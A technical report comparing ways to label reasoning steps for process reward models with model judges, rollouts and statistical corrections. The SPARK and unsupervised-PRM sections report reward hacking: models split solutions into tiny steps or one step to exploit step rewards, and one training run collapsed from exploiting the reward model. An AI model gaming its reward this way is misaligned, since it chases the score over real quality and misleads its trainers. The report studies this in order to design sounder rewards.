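Li and colleagues also found that hard labels beat soft ones, 65.1 to 61.5 for InternVL, and attribute this to sampling noise in the soft labels. Luo and colleagues found the opposite with eight rollouts, where soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy on individual steps and hard labels gave 63.3%. Neither result settles which is better with a model judge, because both teams graded rollouts by checking answers. If the judge approves 20% of failed rollouts (f = 0.20), a step from which every rollout fails still gets 3.2 approvals out of 16 on average, so three approvals are weak evidence that any rollout succeeded.

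### Replacing rollouts with answer probabilities

The method in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* needs no rollouts. It takes the known correct answer and four plausible wrong ones, and reads off how probable a language model finds each answer with and without the step in front of it. The score of a step is:

- score = (change in log-probability of the correct answer) − (average change in log-probability of the wrong answers)

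If a step doubles the probability of the correct answer and halves that of each wrong one, the score is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. The method averages the score over four wordings of the prompt and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. When the score used only the correct answer, the trained model ranked steps worse than chance.

The paper compares the method to running eight rollouts per step and to a hybrid that uses rollouts only for the first step, where the probabilities are noisiest. Costs are for 10,000 solutions, relative to the cost of rollouts. The MATH500 column gives accuracy when the process reward model picks one of eight solutions.

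| Labels | Time | Generated tokens | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts per step | 100% | 100% | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4% |
| Answer probabilities | 16% | 2% | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2% |
| Hybrid | 30% | 18% | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4% |

The savings are more convincing than the gains in quality. Elsewhere, the paper gives 39.5 on ProcessBench and 50.4% on MATH500 for what appears to be the same method, and the advantage over rollout labels depends on the setup. Rollout labels scored higher on ProcessBench (37.9 to 35.6) when the training objective compared pairs of steps, and slightly higher on MATH500 when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced the labels.

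Both this method and Li and colleagues' analysis assume a known correct final answer. A judge could count the successes in Li and colleagues' setup, but some of them would be false approvals. It is harder to see how a judge could help with this method, which needs the text of the answer and not a grade. Two good recommendations to the clinic manager could have almost no sentences in common, so the probability of any one of them would be weak evidence of whether a step made a good recommendation more likely.

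## Published pipelines that grade rollouts with a model judge

So far in this report, the judge's error rates have been assumptions or measurements from other tasks. Three published systems use a model's verdicts on finished work to assign values to the steps that led to it. MAHALO, which Shen and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, follows the Monte Carlo procedure closely. RepoSearch-R1, an agent that answers questions about code, and OpenPRM, a reward model for general instructions, use parts of it.

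| | MAHALO (engagement) | RepoSearch-R1 | OpenPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Qwen2.5-72B judge | Qwen3-Coder-480B judge with a reference answer | Reward models |
| Measured agreement with people | 75.8% and 77.0% | None reported | None reported for the scores behind the labels |
| Samples | 8 rollouts per step | 8 rollouts per question, spread over a tree | 64 finished answers per prompt |
| Value of a step | Majority label | Average score of the rollouts through it | Average score of the answers that share it |
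| Use of the value | Trains a process reward model | Steers the search | Trains a reward model on pairs |

### MAHALO's labels for engaging explanations

MAHALO tries to improve a model on several goals at once. In mathematics, the goals are a correct answer, which a program can check, and an engaging explanation, which needs a judge.

To calibrate the judge, Shen and colleagues took 50 problems from the MATH training set and had a model write four solutions to each. Half the solutions came from a prompt that asked for intuitive explanations and relatable examples, and half from one that asked for formal notation and as little explanation as possible. People marked the 200 solutions as engaging or not, and the judge agreed with them 75.8% of the time.

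The paper doesn't say whether that figure comes from solutions kept out of the calibration. This could matter, because a second judge, which grades tutoring dialogues, was 80% accurate on its calibration examples and 66% accurate on new ones. The figure also can't be a simple share of the 200, since 75.8% of 200 is 151.6, so it is either an average over several runs or annotators or a result on part of the set.

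The calibration set was probably also easier to grade than the real rollouts. The judge's instructions describe engaging and unengaging mathematics in nearly the same words as the two prompts that produced the solutions, so the judge could score well by recognizing which prompt a solution came from. Rollouts written under a single ordinary prompt would differ less from one another.

The team then produced 11,800 majority labels with eight rollouts per step, which implies about 94,000 judged rollouts.

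### What a majority of eight can repair

Suppose the judge errs 24.2% of the time on both engaging and unengaging solutions, and its errors on the eight rollouts are independent. If all eight are truly engaging, the judge approves at least five of them 90% of the time, so the vote is more accurate than a single judgment, which is right 76% of the time. The benefit shrinks quickly when the rollouts are mixed. If six of the eight are truly engaging, the step gets its positive label 68% of the time, and if five are, only 51%.

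The judge's errors on the eight solutions are probably not independent, because the solutions share a prefix. Shen and colleagues report an average of 9 to 12 steps per problem, so at step 8 of 10 the completions share about four fifths of their text. An answer checker ignores the shared text, but a judge grading engagement considers the whole solution, so the shared text affects every verdict. If the judge's errors are always the same across all eight, the label is right only 76% of the time.

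Shen and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama process reward model on the labels and report an "evaluation accuracy" of 92.5%. They don't say which labels they tested it against, but they report no human labels of steps, so they almost certainly used more majority labels from the same judge. If so, the 92.5% shows that the process reward model predicts the judge's labels well, including the mistaken ones, but isn't evidence that the labels are right.

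Judging by the 92.5% figure, verdicts from one prefix are probably correlated. If the errors were independent, sampling eight new rollouts would sometimes flip a step's label, and no predictor can anticipate such flips. Under the assumptions above, a perfect predictor would be right 90% of the time on steps whose completions are all engaging, 98% on steps where none are, and less often in between. A real model's 92.5% is suspiciously close to that ceiling, although a large majority of negative labels could also explain the number, as could evaluation steps taken from the same solutions as training steps.

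### Guided decoding and the prompt that nearly matched it

Shen and colleagues used the process reward model to guide a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as it wrote solutions. For each step, they generated five candidates and kept the one with the highest score. On 500 MATH problems, averaged over three runs, the share of engaging solutions rose from 51.3% to 71.9%. Answer accuracy rose from 68.5% to 70.1%, a change smaller than the spread between runs.

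The Qwen judge that labeled the rollouts also graded these solutions, so a process reward model that had learned the judge's mistakes would have raised the score too.

In an appendix, the team reports that 70.1% of solutions were engaging when they left out the process reward model and used only the prompt that asks for intuitive explanations and relatable examples. That one-sentence instruction did nearly as well as guidance from the process reward model, which required 94,000 judged rollouts. Using both raised the figure to 90.3%, so the process reward model adds something the prompt alone doesn't.

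The team also tested an alternative to the labels that needed no rollouts. They had the same judge grade whole solutions, built 7,930 pairs of better and worse ones, and fine-tuned the model on these together with pairs chosen for correct answers. The fine-tuned model reached 87.3% engagement and 72.5% ordinary answer accuracy.

Adding step guidance to that fine-tuned model under the ordinary prompt lowered engagement to 68.1%. The 90.6% for the combination in the paper's main results comes from runs with the engaging prompt. The drop may have happened because the step labels describe how a different model's solutions tend to turn out, and fine-tuning had changed the model that finishes the work. Shen and colleagues don't test this. They also didn't train a process reward model on any other kind of engagement label, so the gains can't be credited to the rollouts in particular.

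They did test how much the results depend on the process reward model's quality, by ignoring its ranking at random and picking any of the candidates. With the ranking ignored half the time, engagement was 59.8%, which they describe as retaining 83.2% of the clean score. But the gain over the unguided model fell from 20.5 points to 8.5. Losing more than half the gain is about what one would expect from skipping the ranking half the time. The experiment doesn't cover the more worrying kind of error, where the scorer consistently rates the wrong step higher.

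### A second judge and three people

To see whether the gains depended on the judge, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the same kind of comparison with the same instructions. GPT-4o rated 81.1% of the unguided solutions and 89.9% of the guided ones as engaging. They describe this as a close match in direction and scale, but the 8.7-point gain is less than half the 20.5-point gain with the Qwen judge.

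The claim looks stronger after accounting for GPT-4o's leniency. GPT-4o rated only 18.9% of solutions unengaging without guidance, and guidance cut that share by 46%, compared with 42% under the Qwen judge. The proportional effects are therefore reasonably close, though both judges could be biased toward the features listed in their shared instructions.

Three human annotators graded a smaller sample of solutions to 100 problems, from both the original model and the fine-tuned one, without any step guidance.

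| Grader | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge | 46% | 85% | 39 |
| Annotator 1 | 39% | 68% | 29 |
| Annotator 2 | 62% | 91% | 29 |
| Annotator 3 | 80% | 94% | 14 |
| Majority of the annotators | 64% | 87% | 23 |

Every annotator's ratings improved, but the judge's improved by far the most. The annotators also disagreed widely, rating between 39% and 80% of the original model's solutions as engaging, so even a perfect judge would have no precise standard to match.

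The judge agreed with the annotators' majority on 77.0% of the outputs. That sounds useful until one notices that the majority called 151 of the 200 outputs engaging, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed on 75.5%. The error rates are more informative, and they follow from the published figures. The judge approved 131 outputs, 20 fewer than the majority, and disagreed with it on 46. So it must have rejected 33 engaging outputs and approved 13 unengaging ones:

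- r = 33 / 151 = 0.219
- f = 13 / 49 = 0.265
- J = 1 − 0.265 − 0.219 = 0.516

The same counts reproduce the paper's kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With only 49 unengaging outputs, f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.40.

If a judge with these rates made independent errors, a step with no correct rollouts would get a positive hard label 91% of the time at eight rollouts, but a positive majority label only 3% of the time. With J at about 0.5, telling two steps apart takes roughly four times as many rollouts as it would with a perfect grader. The rates come from finished solutions by two models, and nobody measured them on the rollouts used to compute the labels.

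### Rolling out a conversation

MAHALO also covers Python tutoring, where the process reward model scores one turn of a dialogue. A rollout from a tutor's message requires a student to reply. Shen and colleagues thought this would take too many resources, so they made their tutoring labels without rollouts, but they did simulate a student to evaluate the results. They told a model to write the next student turn in the student's tone and at the same level of understanding. Trained process reward models then scored the exchange for accuracy and engagement.

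Choosing tutor messages with the engagement scorer raised measured engagement from 34% to 47%. Choosing them with the accuracy scorer lowered it to 27%.

A simulated student adds a second source of error. If it is more patient than real students, a confusing message will lead to a good conversation too often, and the message may get too high a value even if the scorer grades that conversation correctly. This error could grow if rollouts continued for several turns.

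### RepoSearch-R1 and judged search over code

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search*, used judged rollouts to train an agent that answers questions about software projects. The questions and reference answers come from resolved GitHub issues. In each round, the agent writes a thought, calls one tool (for example, a keyword search or a command that opens a file) and reads the result. After the last round, it writes an answer.

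RepoSearch-R1 uses Qwen3-Coder-480B as the judge. The model reads the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and scores completeness from 1 to 100. RepoSearch-R1 then converts the score into one of six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The team's reason is that a judge can't reliably distinguish a 45 from a 55, and both become 0.6. The problem remains near the cutoffs, where a 60 becomes 0.6 but a 61 becomes 0.8.

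For each question, the system builds a tree in which each node is one round and has at most two children. It runs eight rollouts from the question to a final answer and adds each answer's score to every node on its path. A node's average score estimates how good the final answer tends to be from that round, and serves as a soft label, which is a graded score instead of a yes or no.

Each average uses very few samples. If the eight rollouts spread evenly, four pass through each possible first round, two through each second round and one through each third. Runs can last up to ten rounds, so most nodes get their value from a single verdict.

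The samples also aren't independent, because the averages decide where the next rollout goes. The search favors the node with the highest priority:

- priority = average score + w × √(ln(parent's visits) / node's visits)

The second term favors nodes with few visits, but its weight w falls from 2.0 to 0.2 over the eight rollouts, so late rollouts concentrate on the path with the best average, even if the judge's mistakes raised that average. Suppose two first rounds are equally good, but the judge has overrated the answers from one of them by one tier. After seven rollouts, the overrated round has an average of 0.8 from four visits, and the other has 0.6 from three. If w were still 2.0, their priorities would be 2.20 and 2.21, and the search would try the other round. With w at 0.2, the priorities are 0.94 and 0.76, so the last rollout goes to the overrated round.

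RepoSearch-R1 uses the averages only to influence which runs it collects. It doesn't store them as labels or train a process reward model on them. In training, each run's reward is its own final score plus a bonus for successful tool calls that is too small to lift an answer into the next tier. A judge's mistake about one answer therefore enters that run's reward in full, with no averaging over rollouts.

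On 170 test questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.528 with the tools before training and peaked at 0.631 during training with RepoSearch-R1. Search-R1, an ordinary reinforcement learning method with the same number of rollouts, peaked at 0.622, a gap equivalent to seven of the 170 answers moving up one tier. Li and colleagues emphasize that RepoSearch-R1 peaked after 80 training steps instead of 120, a 33% gain in efficiency. But scores vary a lot between checkpoints. Within the same four training steps, RepoSearch-R1 rose from 0.578 to 0.621 and Search-R1 fell from 0.622 to 0.578. On this evidence, neither the difference in peak score nor the difference in training steps looks reliable.

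The team used the same kind of judged completeness score to train the agent and to test it. They acknowledge that the agent may have learned to raise its score without becoming more accurate, and suggest using human review or several judges. The paper doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people, either on answers or on individual rounds. Grading completeness should be easier than grading engagement, because the judge can find missing points by comparing the answer with a reference.

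### OpenPRM and answers that happen to share a beginning

*OpenPRM* (ICLR 2025), a paper on process rewards in open domains, comes close to Monte Carlo step labelling but samples nothing from a prefix. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues sampled 64 complete answers to each prompt from Llama models and scored them with existing outcome reward models trained on human preferences. They then split the answers into sentences and merged nearly identical sentences that appeared at the same position after the same beginning. The value of a merged sentence is the average score of all the answers that contain it.

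Answers that share a beginning serve as rollouts, as with the outcome scorer for the Game of 24, so 64 answers supply values for every sentence in them. But answers soon diverge. Dozens may share an opening sentence, while a sentence in the middle often belongs to only one answer, and its value is then just that answer's score. Merging sentences by similar spelling also risks combining two that differ only by the word "not".

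The paper's example shows how a grading error affects step labels. Three answers to a question about a logical fallacy all choose the correct option, but one scores 0 and the others score 1. The rejected answer shares its harmless opening sentence with an accepted one, so that sentence gets 0.5.

OpenPRM trains on pairs of sentences whose values differ by more than a threshold, which discards many comparisons that noise could reverse. The threshold doesn't help when the graders consistently overrate one kind of answer. One such bias, toward longer responses, did shrink, as the correlation between a response's length and its score fell from 0.37 in the reward model the team started from to 0.05 after training.

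Zhang and colleagues compared choosing the best of 16 finished answers with a search that keeps the four best partial answers after each sentence. With both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral-Nemo, the search did better on AlpacaEval 2, which a GPT-4 judge grades, and on two sets of general and scientific questions. It did worse on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer obeys the instructions, and on MMLU-Pro and MATH. On MATH, the Llama model scored 52.8 with the search and 58.8 when choosing among finished answers.

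Neither MAHALO nor RepoSearch-R1 reports a comparison with human ratings of steps. OpenPRM does, but only for its trained model, not for the values the model learned from. On the human-labeled steps of PRM800K's test set, the trained model scored 68.1, compared with 61.0 for the reward model it started from and 63.4 for that reward model after further training on whole answers. Several general reward models scored between 50 and 54 on the same test, and a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's data scored 56.9.

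So the sentence values seem to have taught the model something about individual steps that whole answers could not. But PRM800K contains only mathematics, and OpenPRM's training data included about 20,000 pairs of partial solutions to MATH problems. Those pairs may account for much of the gain, and the result doesn't show whether sentence values averaged from the scores of essays or chat replies agree with people's judgments of those sentences.

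## Asking the judge about the step instead of its completions

A judge can also read a prefix and decide whether its last step is good, which takes one call per step and no rollouts.

The argument for spending the extra compute on rollouts is that finished work may be easier to grade than a fragment, a rollout label reflects what a step leads to, and each label pools several verdicts. But the label also depends on the completer, and random variation in its completions adds to the error from the judge's mistakes.

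### Whether finished answers are easier to grade

Even finished work can be hard for a model to judge. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), language models judged whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete, and clinicians annotated the same answers. The judges' AUC, the chance of ranking a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time.

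Judges also differ in how they treat text that breaks off. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared scores for 35 truncated answers from a dental hygiene coach with scores for 365 complete ones. Qwen3.8-27B gave the complete answers 0.990 for relevance and the truncated ones 0.607, while Granite-4.2-30B gave both groups almost the same score for correctness. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated answers slightly higher for completeness than the complete ones. All the truncated answers came from one small model, so other faults in its writing may have affected the scores. Every prefix breaks off before the end, so a judge like Qwen3.8-27B might mark steps down for being unfinished, whatever their quality.

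*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, a judge reads a partial answer and estimates the probability that the same model would complete it well. That probability is the true success rate q, which rollouts are meant to measure. The judge has to guess it from the text so far, without information about the model's ability.

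The team used these estimates to steer a search on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. At each step, the writer produced 4, 8 or 20 one-line continuations, and the judge kept the best 1, 2 or 5 partial answers. The judge could see a rubric for each question, but the writer could not. A larger model then graded the final answers against the rubric. The table gives the scores with the better of the two judges, Qwen3-30B.

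| Writer and questions | Single answer, no search | Keep 1 of 4 | Keep 2 of 8 | Keep 5 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

Across both judges, the search beat a single answer in 17 of 24 comparisons, but never for Llama on science. Using the same judges to choose among complete answers to the same questions beat a single answer in all 32 comparisons. Choosing among four complete answers gained 7.8 points on average, while the search with four continuations per step lost about 0.9 points on average.

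This supports the view that finished answers are easier to grade, though not conclusively. Keeping only one partial answer at each step discards a lot of variety, which could hurt the search even if the estimates were good. The team also didn't run rollouts from the partial answers, so nobody knows how close the judge's estimates came to q.

### Rollout labels, judge labels and human labels compared

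In mathematics, a judge that reads the steps themselves does better. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen labeled the same 860,000 samples in two ways. For one set of hard labels, they ran eight rollouts per step and compared the final answers with known ones. For the other, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked each solution step by step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each set, and two more for comparison, one on the Math-Shepherd data and one on PRM800K's human labels.

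| Source of labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Errors found when the final answer was right | Accuracy choosing among 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd rollouts | 440,000 | 28.9 | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| Qwen team's rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 22.2% | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 26.2% | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 38.2% | 64.9% |

The judge's labels produced an error detector 6.4 points better than the one from rollout labels, and human labels produced the best detector with the least data. The rollouts were graded against an answer key, which wouldn't exist for an essay or a business plan. If a judge had graded them instead, the rollout labels would probably have done worse. However, ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, which is what the judge was asked and not quite what rollouts measure.

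The last column almost reverses the order, but the differences are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2% without any reward model. Choosing by final answer also gives no credit for noticing bad reasoning behind a right answer. The team checked solutions with right answers by hand and found faulty reasoning in 5.1% of those to GSM8K's word problems and 43.4% of those to Omni-MATH's Olympiad-level problems.

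When asked directly to find the errors in ProcessBench, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 61.2, about 15 points more than the model trained on its labels. Some gap is expected because the trained model is about a tenth of the size. But a team that needs to inspect only a few thousand steps would do better to ask the large judge than to train a small model on its verdicts.

### Keeping only the labels on which both methods agree

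Zhang and colleagues then combined the two methods. They kept a solution only if both methods located the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. The model trained on these scored 46.3, about the same as the 46.5 from the judge's labels alone. So adding the rollouts allowed training on less data but didn't improve the result.

On a larger set of 3 million samples, the same filter kept half of the data and raised the score from 40.2 to 66.5 with hard labels, and to 49.3 with soft ones. This is the study's most impressive result, but the team doesn't report a score for the judge's labels alone on those samples, so the improvement could come mostly from the judge. The 7-billion-parameter model that the team released, also trained on filtered labels, reached 73.5. The judge itself scored only 61.2, so the method did more than copy the judge.

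A filter like this works if the two methods make different mistakes. Suppose each mislabels 20% of steps. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of steps, and about 6% of those labels are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every step, and 20% of the labels are still wrong.

An answer checker ignores the reasoning that a judge reads, so the two have quite different weaknesses. Much of that difference disappears when a judge also grades the rollouts. In the clinic example, a judge convinced by the misread survey figure could approve both step 3 and most of the rollouts from it, so the filter would keep the wrong label. Using one model to read the steps and another to grade the rollouts might help, but judges from different families also share many mistakes.

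The team's advice to label a step positive after a single success doesn't transfer to a judge either, because one false approval would be enough. That rule gave the best results with an answer checker, where requiring more than half of the rollouts to succeed lowered the ProcessBench score from 40.2 to 36.6.

### Pooling verdicts without rollouts

A judge can also give several verdicts on a step by checking it repeatedly, without rollouts. In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A stronger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 times without seeing the answer. A majority vote of the 16 checks labelled each step correct or incorrect. The team used one written check that matched the majority on every step as a training example.

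The process reward model trained on these examples scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while a model trained on single checks scored 63.9, so pooling added 3.6 points. Pooling also made up for the verifier not seeing the correct answer, since a model trained on checks from a verifier that had seen it scored 66.4.

The method took about a million checks. If the solutions averaged ten steps, labeling them with eight rollouts per step would have taken about 5 million rollouts and the same number of verdicts. But repeated checks of the same text correct only a judge's occasional mistakes.

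Grading all the steps in one call saves money but may reduce accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared judges that graded every rubric item in one call with judges that graded each item separately, and the single call was less accurate in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, mostly on items in the early and middle parts of the rubric. The same could happen with steps in a long solution, though the team tested only rubric items.

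SPARK's reinforcement learning results are often better than those from checking answers, but they provide little evidence about rewarding steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model trained on SPARK's rewards averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% with rewards from an answer checker. In the SPARK run, the reward was only the final verdict on the whole solution, which the reward model gave after writing out its opinion of each step.

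Rahman and colleagues tried rewarding steps, but the model being trained exploited the rewards. When 40% of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many tiny steps. When each step's reward was divided by the number of steps, the model put the whole solution into one step. The best method gave a step credit only if the verdicts on the step and the solution agreed. It averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone, but it needed a penalty to stop the model from adding steps. A model could exploit any process reward model in the same ways, including one trained on rollout labels.

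### Learning from a model's own probabilities

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026) uses neither answers nor step labels, and it doesn't even ask for a written verdict. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reads a solution with a plus sign after each correct step and a minus sign after the first wrong one. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues try the minus sign in different places and score each position by how probable the model finds the signs:

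- score of position j = log p(minus after step j) + the sum of log p(plus) over all earlier steps

For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a plus after step 1 and 0.6 to a minus after step 2, an error at step 2 scores log 0.9 + log 0.6, or about −0.62. The model scores several solutions in one prompt, so its labels for one can affect its labels for the next. The score can then become very high simply because every solution has its error at the same position, so the team had to add a correction. They then trained a process reward model to choose high-scoring positions.

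The baseline was the same base model scoring each solution separately. Compared with it, F1 on ProcessBench rose by 8.5 points on grade-school problems and by about 13 on the two Olympiad sets, and the average rose from roughly 37 to 48. (The 15 points in the paper's summary refer to accuracy, not F1.) The comparison shows that joint scoring and training help, but the baseline is a weak judge that doesn't write out any reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 when it wrote out its reasoning.

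In reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model trained only on the unsupervised rewards averaged about 47% on three benchmarks, compared with 43% for one trained with an answer checker. The team also trained a process reward model on PRM800K's human labels, with the same architecture and data. When a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained against it, training collapsed within 50 iterations because the model learned to exploit the reward. With the unsupervised rewards, the same model finished training and showed no sign of exploiting them.

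The team doesn't have a full explanation, and the advantage did not hold for a general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B model, which learned to exploit both reward models. Still, the result is a reason not to choose labels by ProcessBench score alone, since a process reward model that finds fewer errors can be the safer reward.

### Judging a conversation as it unfolds

Shen and colleagues labeled tutoring dialogues without rollouts by showing their judge the dialogue up to a given turn and using its verdict as the label. They wrote that this "trades the robustness of rollout-based evaluation for computational efficiency." To reduce the extra noise, they suggested careful calibration, several judges or several annotators.

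Asking about the step directly may make the labels much less accurate. If the new examples on which this judge was 66% accurate were half good and half bad, its J was 0.32. A label from one verdict has the judge's full error rate, whereas a majority of eight rollouts could average some of the error away if the errors were independent. But Shen and colleagues made no rollout labels for tutoring, so they have no evidence that rollouts would have been better. Labels from eight conversations with an unrealistic simulated student might well have been worse.

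For tasks without clear steps, such as general questions, the paper proposes scoring partial answers with a reward model trained on complete ones. That seems hard to justify, because the paper criticizes earlier methods for the same mismatch.

### Spreading one verdict over the words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, get finer rewards from a judge that has seen only the finished answer. The judge decides whether the answer meets one item of a rubric. A backward pass through the judge then estimates how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributed to the verdict, and the method converts these contributions into positive shares that add up to 1:

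- reward for a token = its share × the reward for meeting the item

If three sentences have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a one-point item, they receive those amounts. An unmet item gives no points to any sentence, so the method can penalize a particular sentence only if the rubric has an item with negative points that describes the fault. The shares also depend on what persuaded the judge, whether or not it was right. If the 8% figure convinced the judge to approve the clinic recommendation, the misreading could receive most of the reward.

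The method still improved training. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with it, using a frozen copy of itself as the judge, scored 1.9 to 5.0 points higher than with ordinary GRPO on four sets of medical and scientific questions. Grad2Reward also matched or beat three methods based on process reward models on five of six mathematics benchmarks.

The paper also tests two simpler ways of dividing the reward that use only the size of the gradient. Each scores higher than ordinary GRPO on two test sets and lower on two. The paper's table shows them well ahead of GRPO, but its GRPO row repeats the scores of the untrained model. Dividing a verdict among the tokens therefore doesn't help much by itself, and the benefit depends on how the shares are calculated.

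### When each approach should win

Asking the judge directly about the step should work better when the fault is visible in the step, the judge can see it, and the completer often repairs mistakes. In step 3 of the clinic answer, for example, anyone who compares the step with the survey can see the error. Even a judge that misses this error 70% of the time when asked about the step would be wrong less often than the majority label from eight rollouts, which is positive 89% of the time.

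Rollouts should work better when a step is a choice whose merits become clear only later, such as starting a research plan with interviews instead of a prototype. A judge reading that step has to guess the consequences, and the search results on scientific questions suggest that such guesses can be poor. The rollouts need to come from the model that will do the work, and the judge has to be good at grading the finished result. If J is low, a stronger judge would probably be a better use of money than extra rollouts.

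Long agent runs and conversations with people are expensive or impossible to repeat eight times from every step, so judging the step directly is often the only practical option. If the goal is only to train a model on finished answers, Grad2Reward or a plain final verdict removes the need for step labels.

When a program can check the final answer, it makes sense to use both rollouts and direct verdicts and keep the labels on which they agree. No study described here has compared judge-graded rollouts with direct verdicts on the same steps in open-ended work, so the evidence for rollouts there is indirect.

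## Correcting the labels and testing whether they track step quality

One way to correct for a fallible judge is to have experts grade a small sample of finished outputs, see where the judge differs from them, and adjust its other verdicts accordingly. This works well for averages over many outputs. It works for a single step's label only if the judge makes mistakes on rollouts from that step about as often as it did in the sample.

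### Inverting the approval rate

The outputs that experts have graded are called a calibration set. The judge's verdicts on the bad ones give f, and its verdicts on the good ones give r. The formula a = f + Jq can then be solved for the true success rate:

- estimated q = (a − f) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to correct disease rates measured with an imperfect screening test. If the clinic judge has f = 0.20 and r = 0.10 after every step, the approval rate of 0.375 at step 3 is corrected to 0.175 / 0.70 = 0.25, the true value.

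An actual label comes from a few rollouts, though, and the correction magnifies their noise. With eight rollouts, no approvals gives an estimate of −0.29, three approvals give 0.25 and eight give 1.14. Step 3 gets a negative estimate about one time in seven. If f and r are known exactly, the variance is:

- variance of the estimate = a(1 − a) / (K × J²)

Correcting the soft label raises its standard deviation at step 3 from 0.17 to 0.24. If the judge's J were 0.30, the correction would more than triple the standard deviation.

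The correction doesn't change how the steps rank, because it subtracts the same f from every label and divides by the same J. It helps methods that use the labels' values and not only their ranking, such as SCAN, which divides by self-confidence, or methods that multiply step scores. In the clinic example, it changes the ratio of the rate after step 3 to the rate before it from 0.57 to the true value of 0.38.

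In practice, f and r are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance when f comes from m₀ bad outputs and r from m₁ good ones:

- variance = [a(1 − a)/K + (1 − q)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + q² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²

With 100 outputs of each kind and unlimited rollouts, the 95% interval for step 3 is 0.25 ± 0.09. A judge with f = r = 0.35 would widen it to ± 0.25. This error is smaller than the noise from eight rollouts, but it doesn't cancel out in training, because a wrong estimate of f shifts every label in the same direction.

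Lee and colleagues also asked when expert grades are better used to calibrate a judge than to evaluate the outputs directly. Their result implies that, if f and r are equal, calibration can be the better use only if J is at least 0.71, even with unlimited free judge calls. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough for that. But experts can't grade the rollouts from a million steps, so a labeling pipeline may have to rely on calibration anyway.

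### Why a thresholded label can't be corrected

The estimator needs the approval rate, which hard and majority labels don't preserve. A hard label of 1 could come from the judge approving one of eight rollouts, which corrects to −0.11, or all eight, which corrects to 1.14. Putting the label into the formula in place of the rate gives 1.14 for every step labeled 1.

A pipeline that stores the number of approvals can move the threshold instead. A step should get a positive majority label if its estimated success rate is above one half, which means a > f + J/2. For the clinic judge the cut-off is 0.55, so a step still needs five approvals out of eight. For the strict verifier AceMath-7B-RM, the error rates that El Mansouri and colleagues measured give a cut-off of 0.31, so three approvals are enough. If every rollout from a step succeeds, lowering the requirement from five to three raises its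 chance of a positive label from 61% to 95%. The change almost never gives a positive label to a hopeless step.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a different correction in 2023, called prediction-powered inference (PPI). It measures how far the judge's average is from the experts' average on the calibration set and subtracts that difference:

- estimated q = judge's approval rate on all outputs − (judge's approval rate − experts' approval rate on the calibration set)

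Suppose the judge approves 48% of a pipeline's 10,000 rollouts, and experts grade a random 200 of them. The judge approves 96 of the 200 and the experts approve 80, so the judge's approval rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 48% gives a corrected estimate of 40% for all 10,000 rollouts.

The method never divides by J. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the experts' average and uses the judge only to adjust it:

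- estimated q = experts' rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the calibration set)

We choose the weight λ to minimize the variance. It is about two thirds in this example and approaches zero as J does, so a useless judge leaves the experts' average unchanged.

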